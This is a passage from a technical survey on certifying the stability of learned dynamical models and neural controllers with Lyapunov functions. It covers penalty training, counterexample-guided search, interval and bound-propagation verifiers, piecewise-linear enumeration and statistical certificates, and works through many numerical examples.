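where ε bounds the model's error and L is the Lipschitz constant of V. While this holds, V falls towards a level of at most Lε/(1 − ρ), not necessarily to zero.

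When the equations are known, there is no model to correct. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, apply the projection to a copy of the closed loop and train the controller and V to make the real loop match it. The stability of the copy proves nothing about the real loop, so they give two separate theorems:

- The origin is locally exponentially stable whatever the training does, because the controller is a stabilising linear feedback plus a learned term that shrinks like |x|².
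- The origin is globally stable if the mismatch between the real loop and its copy stays below the required rate of decrease everywhere outside the region that the local result covers.

They did not verify the second condition. A check on a grid found violations of the decrease condition only near the origin.

The first test system has a destabilising cubic term. The linear feedback alone succeeded from 8 of 24 starting states, and the learned controller succeeded from all 24. The second system is a Van der Pol oscillator. Sontag's formula, which appears in the table, is a standard way to compute a controller from a known V. The last three columns cover the successful runs that started inside the training region.

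| Controller | Successful starts | Median settling time | Median input energy | Peak input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22 of 24 | 14.8 s | 15.4 | 16.9 |
| Sontag's formula, quadratic V | 24 of 24 | 18.1 s | 12.1 | 41.8 |
| Learned | 24 of 24 | 6.0 s | 20,000 | 8,614 |
| Learned, slower decrease far out | 24 of 24 | 12.6 s | 166 | 28.7 |

The learned controllers were faster than Sontag's formula but used far more energy. The controllers with the highest effort also produced rapidly oscillating inputs. The time step may explain part of this. The simulations used the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with steps of 0.005 seconds, which becomes unstable for decay rates above about 557 per second, and inputs in the thousands can produce rates that high.

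## Training with a penalty and verifying afterwards

Pauli and Barreau's guarantee of global stability depends on an inequality they checked only on a grid. The same difficulty arises whenever the vector field is fixed, as with a physical system with known equations or a controller already in use. A projection layer cannot help here, so one has to train V for the given field and then verify that V decreases at every state.

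### The Lyapunov penalty

The penalty turns the conditions on V into a loss. For sampled states x₁, …, x_N it is

a₁V(0)² + (a₂/N) Σ ReLU(−V(xᵢ)) + (a₃/N) Σ ReLU(∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ)),

with positive weights a₁, a₂ and a₃. Each term is zero when its condition holds at the samples. Chang, Roohi and Gao used a penalty of this form in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019).

The constant function V = 0 also has zero penalty, so later versions use stricter penalties. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) penalises any sample where V is below a small margin or dV/dt is above −ω(x) minus a margin, where ω is a chosen function that is positive away from the origin. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ReLU with softplus, so samples that barely satisfy a condition still contribute to the loss.

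No margin makes up for the gaps between samples. Take dx/dt = −x on [−1, 1], with samples 0.1 apart, and

V = x² + 0.05 sin²(10πx).

At every sample the second term and its slope are zero, so V has the same value and slope there as x², and any penalty computed from these quantities is the same for both functions. But at x = 0.175 the slope of V is −1.22, so dV/dt is +0.21. A finer grid would detect the problem with this V, but would miss the same problem in a function with a faster ripple.

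Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, saw something similar in practice when they trained a controller and a V together for a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. When they stopped after the first stage of training, every simulated trajectory from the estimated region of attraction converged, but a gradient-based search in every run still found states where V increased.

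Proving that V decreases between samples requires a limit on how fast dV/dt can change. For V = x², dV/dt is −2x², whose slope is at most 4 in absolute value on [−1, 1], so dV/dt can rise by at most 0.2 between a sample and the middle of the next gap. This proves the decrease around the samples at ±0.4, where dV/dt is −0.32, but not around those at ±0.3, where it is −0.18.

### The loop of learner and counterexample search

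Chang, Roohi and Gao alternated between training and verification:

1. The learner trains V on the current samples.
2. A solver searches the whole domain for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and training resumes. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends.

They trained a controller at the same time. Li and colleagues point out that the method does not fix the controller's output at the target. The target may then fail to be an equilibrium, which invalidates the guarantee. Boetius and colleagues found the same kind of defect in projection layers. Li and colleagues avoid it with the formula

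u(x) = c tanh(N(x) − N(0) + artanh(u*/c)),

where N is a network, c is the largest allowed input and u* is the input that holds the system at the target.

A single counterexample per round gives the learner little information. The verifier of Yarbrough and colleagues checks V piece by piece and returns a counterexample from every piece that fails. A local optimiser then moves each counterexample to the worst violation nearby before training resumes. Early in one run on the three-variable Lorenz system, with parameters that make it stable, the verifier returned 221 counterexamples in 11.8 seconds. Two competing verifiers each took roughly two seconds to find one counterexample and then stopped.

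Li and colleagues use a search that needs less computation inside the training loop. It starts from random states and uses gradient ascent to increase dV/dt. This finds many violations quickly, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist, so a verifier still has to check the final V.

The loop also needs a good starting point. On the cart-pole and on a planar quadrotor (a drone that moves in a vertical plane), the loop alone never produced a V that passed any test. Li and colleagues therefore begin with a stage that fits V to a solution of Zubov's equation. The training target is

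V(x) = tanh(a∫₀ᵀ|x(t)|ᵖ dt + artanh V(x(T))),

where a and p are positive constants. It needs only a short simulation, since T can be as small as 0.01 seconds. They draw samples from both sides of the current estimate of the boundary, and enlarge the training box to contain the trajectories that converge. The choice of samples mattered a great deal. The cart-pole's final region filled less than 1% of the box, so random samples nearly all fell outside it, and training with them failed every time.

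### An interval bound by hand

Verifiers prove that dV/dt is negative on a whole box of states by computing an upper bound for it. Take dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², so that dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴, on the interval from 0.25 to 0.75. The true maximum there is −0.117. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and adds the results. On the whole interval, the first term is at most −0.125 and the second at most 0.633, so the sum is at most 0.508. This is inconclusive, because it combines the first term at x = 0.25 with the second at x = 0.75. Splitting the interval reduces the mismatch:

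| Interval | Bound on −2x² | Bound on 2x⁴ | Bound on dV/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.633 | 0.508 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.633 | 0.133 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.040 | −0.085 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | −0.281 | 0.125 | −0.156 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | −0.5 | 0.305 | −0.195 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | −0.781 | 0.633 | −0.148 |

The last four rows cover the whole interval and complete the proof. This procedure, called branch and bound, discards every box whose bound is negative and splits the others until none are left or it finds a real violation.

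### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver takes the negation of the claim as a logical formula: some state in the domain has V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. dReal, the solver used in much of the earlier work on continuous-time systems, handles formulas with functions such as tanh and sine by splitting the domain into boxes. Given a numerical tolerance δ, it either proves that no such state exists or returns a small box where the formula would hold if its inequalities were loosened by δ. The proof is therefore reliable, but the counterexample may be false. With δ = 0.001 and dV/dt = −2x², any state within about 0.022 of the origin can appear as a counterexample.

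dReal is also slow. For the Van der Pol oscillator, Li and colleagues report a run time of 39,265 seconds, or almost 11 hours, compared with 3.9 seconds for the verifier α,β-CROWN. On five other two-variable test cases, dReal took between 114 and 1,709 seconds and α,β-CROWN less than four.

### Bound propagation

α,β-CROWN needs fewer splits because it bounds functions by straight lines instead of constants. In the example, −2x² lies below its tangent at x = 0.4, which is 0.32 − 1.6x, and 2x⁴ lies below the chord 1.25x − 0.305. Adding the two lines gives

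dV/dt ≤ 0.015 − 0.35x,

which is at most −0.072 on the interval from 0.25 to 0.75. One bound now does the work of four, because the x terms partly cancel before the maximum is taken. The choice of line matters: with the tangent at x = 0.5, the bound would be +0.008. In a network, the verifier encloses each activation between two lines, passes these through the layers, and tunes their slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

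For a continuous-time system, the verifier must also bound ∇V and its product with f. Li and colleagues added tighter bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid. The products remain difficult because linear bounds on a product of two varying quantities are loose.

Wei and colleagues get their bounds from Taylor expansions. For a smooth function Φ on a box with centre m and half-widths v,

Φ(x) ≤ Φ(m) + |∇Φ(m)|·v + ½H|v|²,

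where |∇Φ(m)| takes absolute values component by component and H bounds the size of the second derivatives. The last term shrinks quickly as the boxes get smaller. A usable H requires a network whose curvature is under control, so they build V from layers that cannot increase distances between states. The formula for H then grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

Their worst-case analysis shows what this gains. On a unit cube in n dimensions, reaching a precision δ takes on the order of (√n K/δ)ⁿ boxes if one knows only a bound K on the slope. With the curvature bound, it takes (nH/δ)^(n/2). For K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001:

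| Variables | Slope bound only | With curvature bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 16 million |
| 8 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The curvature bound halves the exponent, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Real runs need far fewer boxes than this, because most of the domain passes the check while the boxes are still large.

### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU network

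A ReLU network V is linear on each of finitely many pieces, which are polygons in the plane and polytopes in higher dimensions. A linear function on such a piece takes its minimum at a corner, so to check that V is positive, it is enough to evaluate it at the corners. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so the only nonlinear part of dV/dt there is the vector field.

For example, four ReLU units can represent V = |x₁| + |x₂|, which is linear in each quadrant. We can test it on the damped spring, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂, over the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1. In the quadrant with x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0, the gradient of V is (1, −1), so dV/dt = x₁ + 2x₂. This is also linear, so checking the corners is again enough. At the corner (1, 0), dV/dt = 1, so (1, 0) is a counterexample.

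V decreases everywhere if dV/dt is negative on every piece, including its edges, even though V has no gradient on the creases between pieces. A state on a crease moves into one of the adjoining pieces or along their common edge, and in both cases V changes at the rate for an adjoining piece.

Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, first applied this idea to networks with one hidden layer. They searched each piece for the largest dV/dt with a sampling-based optimiser, which is guaranteed to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The second paper of the same name, by Yarbrough and colleagues, replaces this search with branch and bound and extends the method to deep networks. The algorithm starts in one piece, crosses each of its faces by switching the corresponding unit on or off, and repeats this in the next piece. Later layers subdivide each piece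 independently, so many processors can work in parallel. The algorithm enumerated the 6.4 million pieces of one network with eight inputs and 512 hidden units in under 16 minutes.

Yarbrough and colleagues also show that checking positivity is co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can rule out violations quickly for every network. Their method requires strict decrease, so it rejects a V whose derivative is zero at some states, even if LaSalle's principle would prove convergence.

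### The excluded neighbourhood

In the interval example, on any interval from 0 to w, the upper bound on −2x² is 0 and the upper bound on 2x⁴ is 2w⁴, so their sum is positive however small w is. Even the tightest upper bound can't be negative on a box that contains the equilibrium, because dV/dt is zero at that point. Verifiers therefore leave out a small set around the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within 10⁻⁶ of it. They put the radius at about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and 10⁻² for LyZNet, two tools based on dReal, and at about 0.1 for the method of Li and colleagues.

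Leaving out this set weakens the conclusion. Suppose that dV/dt is negative throughout the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ in the domain, and that the velocity points inwards on the parts of the domain's boundary where V ≤ c₂. Li and colleagues prove that every trajectory starting in the set V ≤ c₂ stays in it, enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time, and remains there. Crossing the band takes at most (c₂ − c₁)/m, because dV/dt is at most −m there for some m > 0. But inside V ≤ c₁ the state might circle forever or settle at the wrong point.

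Wei and colleagues instead exclude a ball of radius μ around the origin. A trajectory can still leave this ball, because the level sets of V need not be round. If V lies between k₁|x|² and k₂|x|², the trajectory eventually stays within √(k₂/k₁) μ of the origin. Their method allows for disturbances that never stop, such as an oscillating torque, which make convergence to a point impossible anyway. For an inverted pendulum, they used μ = 0.3.

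Without such disturbances, linearisation can often close the gap. Let A be the Jacobian of f at the equilibrium, and suppose that |f(x) − Ax| ≤ K|x|² nearby. If A′P + PA is minus the identity matrix and P has largest eigenvalue p, the derivative of x′Px is at most

−|x|² + 2pK|x|³,

which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1/(2pK). For the damped spring with an added quadratic term, d²x/dt² + dx/dt + x + x² = 0, K is 1 and the eigenvalues of P are 0.69 and 1.81, as in the first section. So x′Px decreases within 0.276 of the origin. The largest of its level sets that fits inside this ball contains every state within 0.17 of the origin. A verified V that brings every trajectory that close therefore proves convergence as well.

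For a piecewise linear V, the local check is even simpler. Near the origin, each piece that touches it is a cone, and the leading part of dV/dt, ∇V·Ax, is linear on that cone. If this leading part is negative along every edge of every cone, V decreases at all nonzero states close enough to the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues do not include this step, so their numerical check leaves states within 10⁻⁶ of the origin unverified.

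### Run times and verified regions

The times below are for verification alone. For Wei and colleagues they cover only the decrease condition, which takes nearly all the time.

| Method | System | Variables | Time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | six test cases | 2 | 3–4 seconds | arrival in a small set |
| | cart-pole | 4 | 21 hours | arrival in a small set |
| | planar quadrotor | 6 | 58 hours | no trajectory leaves one set |
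| Wei and colleagues | inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | arrival in a small ball |
| | cart-pole | 4 | 13 seconds | arrival in a small ball |
| | planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 minutes | arrival in a small ball |
| | robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | arrival in a small ball |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | two-link arm | 4 | 2.4 minutes | V decreases in a box |
| | epidemic model | 10 | 3 seconds | V decreases in a box |

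The controllers, regions and excluded sets differ between rows, so the times don't show which method is faster. In Wei and colleagues' results, going from four variables to six multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. If that growth continued, ten variables would take several weeks.

For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified only the thin band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This proves that no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0.2, but not that trajectories inside it converge. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, they had no proof of either property. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer searches often still found states where V increased.

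The epidemic model is easy despite its ten variables, which are the infection levels at ten connected places and cannot be negative. If the healthy state is exponentially stable, a weighted sum of these levels decreases throughout the box, so V could be linear. The two-link arm has fewer variables but is much harder, because its equations contain trigonometric functions and a four-layer neural controller. Neither α,β-CROWN nor another verifier, Vibecheck, could verify the same V for the arm within an hour.

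Trajectories can also leave a box even if V decreases throughout it. One of Yarbrough and colleagues' test systems is dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, in which x can grow about 810-fold when y starts at 10, as the first section noted. They use the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10, and trajectories that start on its top edge stay inside only if |x| is initially below about 0.012. The check therefore proves convergence only from sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box (and, strictly, only down to the excluded hole). Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box when they compare the size of their region with those of other methods, although the other methods certify a region of attraction. The comparison is fair for the epidemic model, since no trajectory leaves its box.

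Better training has enlarged the verified regions as much as better verifiers have sped up verification. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used α,β-CROWN to verify controllers in discrete time, where the condition compares V at successive states and needs no gradient. Li and colleagues retrained controllers with this method on an inverted pendulum with a strong motor and obtained regions with an average volume of 71. A later discrete-time method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang reached 488, and Li and colleagues' own method reached 2,947. On the cart-pole, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang's method succeeded in one of five runs, with a volume of 0.93, while Li and colleagues' method succeeded in all five and averaged 306. Both earlier methods train in a fixed box, which limits the region they can find.

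Wei and colleagues report that their verified region covered 72–75% of the state space on their own pendulum, which has a continuing disturbance. Chang, Roohi and Gao's method covered 29%, and a linear controller with a quadratic V covered 23%.

### The verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on common problems. One benchmark, on Lyapunov stability, has 80 problems about a controller and a Lyapunov function V for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables. In each problem, a tool must determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a ring c₁ < V < c₂. The average time limit was about 27 seconds.

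α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Two other tools found nine and eight counterexamples, and no other tool proved anything. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, but Vibecheck's equal score suggests that this was not decisive. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

These proofs took seconds, whereas Li and colleagues needed 58 hours to verify a thin band of states for a quadrotor with the same number of variables. The benchmark is easier because its whole network has only 275 parameters and its dynamics are a small ReLU network, without trigonometric functions, fitted to the quadrotor's equations. The proofs therefore apply to the fitted dynamics, not to the original equations.

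Verifiers also make mistakes. Across the 3,373 problems of the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect and another tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. Rounding can make a close case ambiguous even when the algorithm is right. The organisers checked counterexamples by running the network in a fixed software environment, and accepted one as proof of a violation only if it met the original conditions exactly. If the output missed a condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Near an equilibrium, dV/dt is also this small, which is another reason to treat that region separately.

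### Projection or verification

Only verification can show that an existing system, such as a drone under its current controller, is stable. When learning a model from data, one can either constrain f̂ to be stable or fit it without constraints and then look for a V that proves it stable. If the unconstrained f̂ is unstable, no such V exists, and one has to train it again.

A projected model must compute V and ∇V each time it evaluates a velocity, which Boetius and colleagues found also slows down training. Verification can take days, but it is done only once. Afterwards the model or controller runs at its original speed because V no longer has to be computed.

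Projection also scales to much higher dimensions, because it corrects each velocity at the state where it occurs, without searching the state space. Manek and Kolter applied it to video codes with 320 dimensions, while the hardest verified systems above have between four and eight. Its proof requires some conditions to hold at every state, such as ∇V ≠ 0 away from the target, but a suitable architecture can guarantee these in any dimension.

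Either approach can be too conservative. Projection with an unsuitable V or decay rate alters correct velocities without warning. Verification may certify too small a region or none at all, but users can see when a check fails.

The architectures from earlier sections can reduce what a verifier has to check. Wei and colleagues suggest using the squared norm of a bi-Lipschitz network as V, which would make the positivity check unnecessary. This would save little time, since the positivity check for the eight-variable arm took nine seconds and the check of the decrease condition took 9.5 hours.

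## What stability of the model says about the real system

A stability proof, whether by projection or verification, applies to the model's equations. When those equations are learned from data, the model can be stable even if the real system is not.

A projected model's stability is no evidence about the real system, because the architecture imposes it even with random weights. Training doesn't change this. In the reverse of the first section's example, the true system is dx/dt = 0.01x, which diverges. With V = x² and α = 0.02, the closest a projected model can get is dx/dt = −0.01x, and the two velocities again differ by at most 0.02 for x between −1 and 1.

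Evidence that the real system is stable has to come from the data. If each velocity measurement has a random error of about 0.1 and the states are spread evenly over the interval, 30 samples give the fitted slope a standard error of 0.03, which is too large to determine the slope's sign. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 300 samples. Training an unconstrained network on the same data also helps. If it fits clearly better than the projected one, the system may be unstable, or V or α may be unsuitable. If the two fit equally well, the data are compatible with stability but don't establish it.

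### What carries over when the velocity error is bounded

Let f be the true vector field and f̂ the model, and suppose that |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ δ at every state. If V = |x|² falls at the rate α in the model, then along the true trajectories

dV/dt = 2x·f̂ + 2x·(f − f̂) ≤ −α|x|² + 2δ|x|.

Dividing by 2|x| turns this into a bound on the distance itself, d|x|/dt ≤ −(α/2)|x| + δ, and so

|x(t)| ≤ 2δ/α + (|x(0)| − 2δ/α)e^(−αt/2).

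The true system therefore approaches a ball of radius 2δ/α around the target. For δ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the radius is 0.4, and a trajectory that starts at distance 2 is within 0.5 of the target after about 11 time units.

Stability of the model does not guarantee that the true system converges to the target. The model dx/dt = −0.25x has α = 0.5, but the true system could be dx/dt = −0.25x + 0.1, which settles at 0.4. Convergence can fail even if the target is an equilibrium of the true system. The system dx/dt = −0.25x + 0.1 tanh(10x) has an equilibrium at zero and stays within 0.1 of the model, but its slope at zero is +0.75, so nearby states move away from zero and settle near 0.4 or −0.4.

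Exact convergence requires the model error to shrink to zero as the state approaches the equilibrium. If |f − f̂| ≤ η|x|, the same calculation gives dV/dt ≤ −(α − 2η)V, so the real system converges when η < α/2. This error bound requires the model to have its equilibrium in exactly the right place and to approximate the true Jacobian well there.

The radius also depends on the shape of V. For a quadratic V between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|², it grows to (2δ/α)√(c₂/c₁). With the Lyapunov function found for the damped spring in the first section, an error of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.59.

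The ball must also fit inside the region where the error bound holds. In the diverging system example, δ and α are both 0.02, so the radius is 2, but the error bound holds only up to |x| = 1. The argument therefore does not apply, which is correct because the system diverges.

For learned functions the constants can be far worse. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) derive a margin of |∇V| times the model error for robot arms. Their typical values are V ≥ 0.001|x|² and a gradient of up to about 600 within distance 3 of the origin. Trajectories approach the set V ≤ 600δ/α, and these constants guarantee that the set lies inside the region only if δ is below 0.000015α. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call the constants conservative but "quantitatively meaningful", which is hard to reconcile with that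 figure. Their state also includes the joint angles and the parameter estimates, so V as defined cannot go to zero while the arm tracks a target away from the zero position.

### Certifying an unknown system from samples

A low average loss does not bound the error at every state. Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, obtain such a bound from Lipschitz constants. They assume that the true field has a known Lipschitz constant K, and they compute a constant K̂ for the network. If every pair of state and input lies within r of a sample, and the model's error at the samples is at most e, then everywhere

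|f − f̂| ≤ Kr + e + K̂r.

The first term bounds how much the true velocity can change between the state and its nearest sample, and the last does the same for the model. Suppose |∇V| ≤ M and the solver dReal has proved that dV/dt < −β for the model. If the error bound is below β/M, V also decreases in the true system.

Like the verifiers in the previous section, Zhou and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target. To handle this ball, they assume that the linearisation at the target is known and that a quadratic Lyapunov function is valid on both the ball and a sublevel set of V around it. Under these assumptions, the true system converges to the target itself.

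Putting the published constants into the inequality gives:

| System | K | K̂ | r | e | Error bound | Limit β/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 3.46 | 5.20 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 | 0.0128 | 0.0160 |
| Unicycle following a path | 45 | 108 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.0223 | 0.0226 |
| Inverted pendulum | 33.2 | 633.8 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.0384 | 0.0392 |

All three satisfy the condition, two of them barely. The drawback is the number of samples needed. The oscillator needed 9 million on a square of side 3, a grid of 3,000 by 3,000. (The farthest state from such a grid is actually 0.0007 away, but using that distance raises the error bound only to 0.0146.) The same spacing would take 27 billion samples in three dimensions and 81 trillion in four.

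The printed value of r for the pendulum is hard to believe. Zhou and colleagues describe sampling states and inputs uniformly, but covering the disc of states and the full range of inputs that finely would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ points.

The unicycle example shows that a small steering error can prevent exact convergence. At unit speed, staying on the circular path requires a steering input of 1. The printed controller gives 0.974 at the target, apparently because its bias is arctan 0.2 instead of artanh 0.2. The unicycle therefore settles about 0.0009 away from the path. This is harmless in practice, but the target is not an equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to it.

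Because the systems were simulated, Zhou and colleagues could test each learned V against the true equations, and all three were valid. This tests the guarantee as well as the fit, though on noise-free data. They list noisy measurements, states that are hard to measure, and higher dimensions as open problems.

An even grid wastes most of its samples. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, bound dV/dt directly, without fitting a model. If y is the measured velocity at a sample s, then at any nearby state x

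dV/dt ≤ ∇V(x)·y + K|∇V(x)||x − s|.

Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −x, but we know only that its Lipschitz constant is at most K = 2. Let V = x². A sample at s > 0 has velocity −s, so the upper bound on dV/dt is negative for every x between s/2 and 3s/2. Samples at 1, 0.34 and 0.12 together cover the range from 0.06 to 1.5. An evenly spaced grid would need about 12 samples to cover the same range, because it would have to use the narrow spacing required near 0.06 throughout.

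The algorithm divides the region into triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts) with samples at the corners, and adds a sample wherever the bound is inconclusive. On the Van der Pol oscillator it needed fewer than 500 samples. On the pendulum it stopped without succeeding after 78,182 samples, because the neural controller reacts so sharply that K is above 12,000. The number of samples also grows quickly with the size of the region. For one two-variable system, it rose from 96 at radius 1 to 116,843 at radius 5, and exceeded the limit of 500,000 at radius 10.

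Hsieh and colleagues assume that the system can be started in any state, but they note that this can be costly and that normal operation may never reach some states. They also need K, which they computed from the known equations in most of their tests. An engineer with a real black-box system would have to estimate K, and an estimate that is too low invalidates the proof.

### Statistical certificates

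With noisy data, a guarantee can at best hold with high probability. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) gives an early version for discrete-time systems. It requires the change in V to be below −Lτ at finitely many points, where L is the Lipschitz constant of that change and τ measures how densely the points cover the region. If the dynamics are uncertain, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an error band with each prediction) supplies an upper confidence limit for the change in V, and applying the same check to that limit certifies a region that is safe with high probability. The paper discusses the uncertain case, but its demonstration is a simulated pendulum.

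In that approach, the probability applies to the whole region at once. Other methods only bound the chance that one new trajectory fails, which is much easier. If a fixed V passes on all N independent trajectories, the failure probability is at most ln(1/p)/N with confidence 1 − p. For 1,000 trajectories and 99% confidence, this bound is 0.46%, regardless of the state's dimension.

A V trained on those same trajectories needs a correction because it has already adapted to them. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) gives a correction that depends on how small a subset of the trajectories would have led to the same V. Its certificates prove that the state reaches a goal region within T steps, avoids an unsafe region, or both. To prove that the state reaches the goal, V must be at most zero on the starting set and at least −d outside the goal's interior.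 V must also fall by more than (s + d)/T at each step, where s is its highest value on the starting set. After T steps, V is therefore below −d, so the state must have reached the goal.

The bound scales well with dimension, but it doesn't establish asymptotic stability. The state may leave the goal after T steps, and the probability applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

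A bound on single samples is even weaker. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) trained a network to learn a Lyapunov function for the velocity errors of two robot joints, with the decrease condition relaxed slightly to allow for noise. Using 499 unseen samples, the paper puts an upper bound of 7.39% on the true violation rate, with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives this bound for three violations in 499 independent samples, but successive states of one motion are not independent.

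Even a correct bound of this kind does not imply convergence. If V falls by 1% on 93% of steps and doubles on the other 7%, it grows by about 4% per step in the long run. A proof of convergence would also have to limit how much V can rise in a violation.

*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) also learns V from recorded motion and permits some violations because of noise. The method tests only whether a system is stable "under the given trajectory", and an unstable system can pass that test. For example, if dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₂, the function |x|² falls along any trajectory on the x₁-axis, but trajectories that start off that axis diverge.

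According to *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026), earlier stability results for reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, needed infinite data. The paper develops a guarantee that needs only a finite number of samples.

### Compressed states

Many models do not work with the full state x. An encoder E compresses it into a shorter code z, and the model dz/dt = g(z) describes how the code moves. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* identifies the error that matters in continuous time:

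|J(x)f(x) − g(E(x))| ≤ γ,

where J is the Jacobian of E. The first term is the true velocity of the code and the second is the predicted one. If V has Lipschitz constant L and falls at the rate ρ in the latent model, then V(E(x)) in the true system falls towards a level of at most Lγ/ρ. This is the residual-ball argument again, applied to the code.

The bound limits the code E(x), but many full states share each code. Suppose again that dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₂, and let the encoder keep only x₁. The latent model dz/dt = −z is then exact, so γ is zero. The code converges to zero, but the full state diverges unless x₂ starts at zero.

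Principal component analysis could easily produce this encoder. If x₁ is around 1 in the data and x₂ around 0.001, dropping x₂ loses about a millionth of the variance. But x₂ grows to 0.15 after 5 time units and to 22 after 10. The cylinder-wake model in an earlier section kept 99.9% of the energy, but that doesn't show that the discarded part stays small either.

A decoder D can restore a statement about x. If D(0) = 0, D has Lipschitz constant L_D, and the reconstruction error |x − D(E(x))| stays below s, then

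|x| ≤ L_D|E(x)| + s.

The bound on s has to hold at every later state of the true trajectory, and a low reconstruction error on the training data does not ensure that.

The scale of the latent code is arbitrary, which can make a bound look better than it is. *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (2025) proves that scaling up the code reduces the effect of a latent error of fixed size, because the decoder shrinks the error. Scaling therefore helps with rounding errors but not with a fitting error that grows with the code.

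*HALO* (2026) tests empirically whether stability in a learned model carries over to the full system for legged robots. It learns latent dynamics with an autoencoder, estimates a region of attraction with a latent Lyapunov function, and decodes 2,000 points from this region into full robot states. About 99.9% of them were stable. The rate was lower for points from a surrounding hypercube, for example 75.6% on the G1 humanoid. This suggests that the latent region is informative about the full system's stability. However, the test covered only states produced by the decoder, and a push can move a robot into states that the decoder never produces.

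### Partial observation and states outside the data

A sensor that measures only some variables has the same effect as an encoder that discards the rest. If we measure only the position of the damped spring, no function of position alone can be a Lyapunov function. The spring is still moving when it passes through its rest position, so any V with its minimum there must rise again. A model that predicts velocity from position alone cannot overshoot the rest position.

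One remedy is to use several recent measurements as the state. Two positions a short time τ apart determine the spring's velocity, but computing it this way amplifies noise. With position errors of up to 0.001 and τ = 0.01, the estimated velocity can be off by 0.2. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a method that infers the latent state from a longer sequence with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the model's prediction. Any stability result still concerns the inferred state rather than the true one.

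The data give no bound on the model's error outside the region they cover. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −x + x³, measured only between −0.5 and 0.5, and the model is dx/dt = −x. In that interval the error is at most 0.125 and shrinks fast enough near zero to prove that the true system converges from every measured state. But the true system diverges beyond x = 1, where the model still returns to zero, and the data do not show this.

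### Evidence from physical systems

Testing a guarantee on hardware means measuring the model's error or checking that V decreases along real trajectories from many starting states. The experiment with two robot joints comes close to this, since it counts violations on new data. Most other experiments measure accuracy or success at a task.

The water tanks modelled by Roth and colleagues are an exception, because the correct resting level was known. The stability guarantee held for every model, but the models settled at the wrong level.

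In the robot-arm experiments of Boetius et al. and of Stölzle et al., the model is a motion plan. Its stability makes the planned motion converge, and a separate controller has to make the arm follow it. The successful runs show that the plan and the controller work well together. If the arm's velocity always stays within δ of the planned velocity at its current position, the residual-ball bound applies to the arm too, but these experiments were not designed to measure δ.

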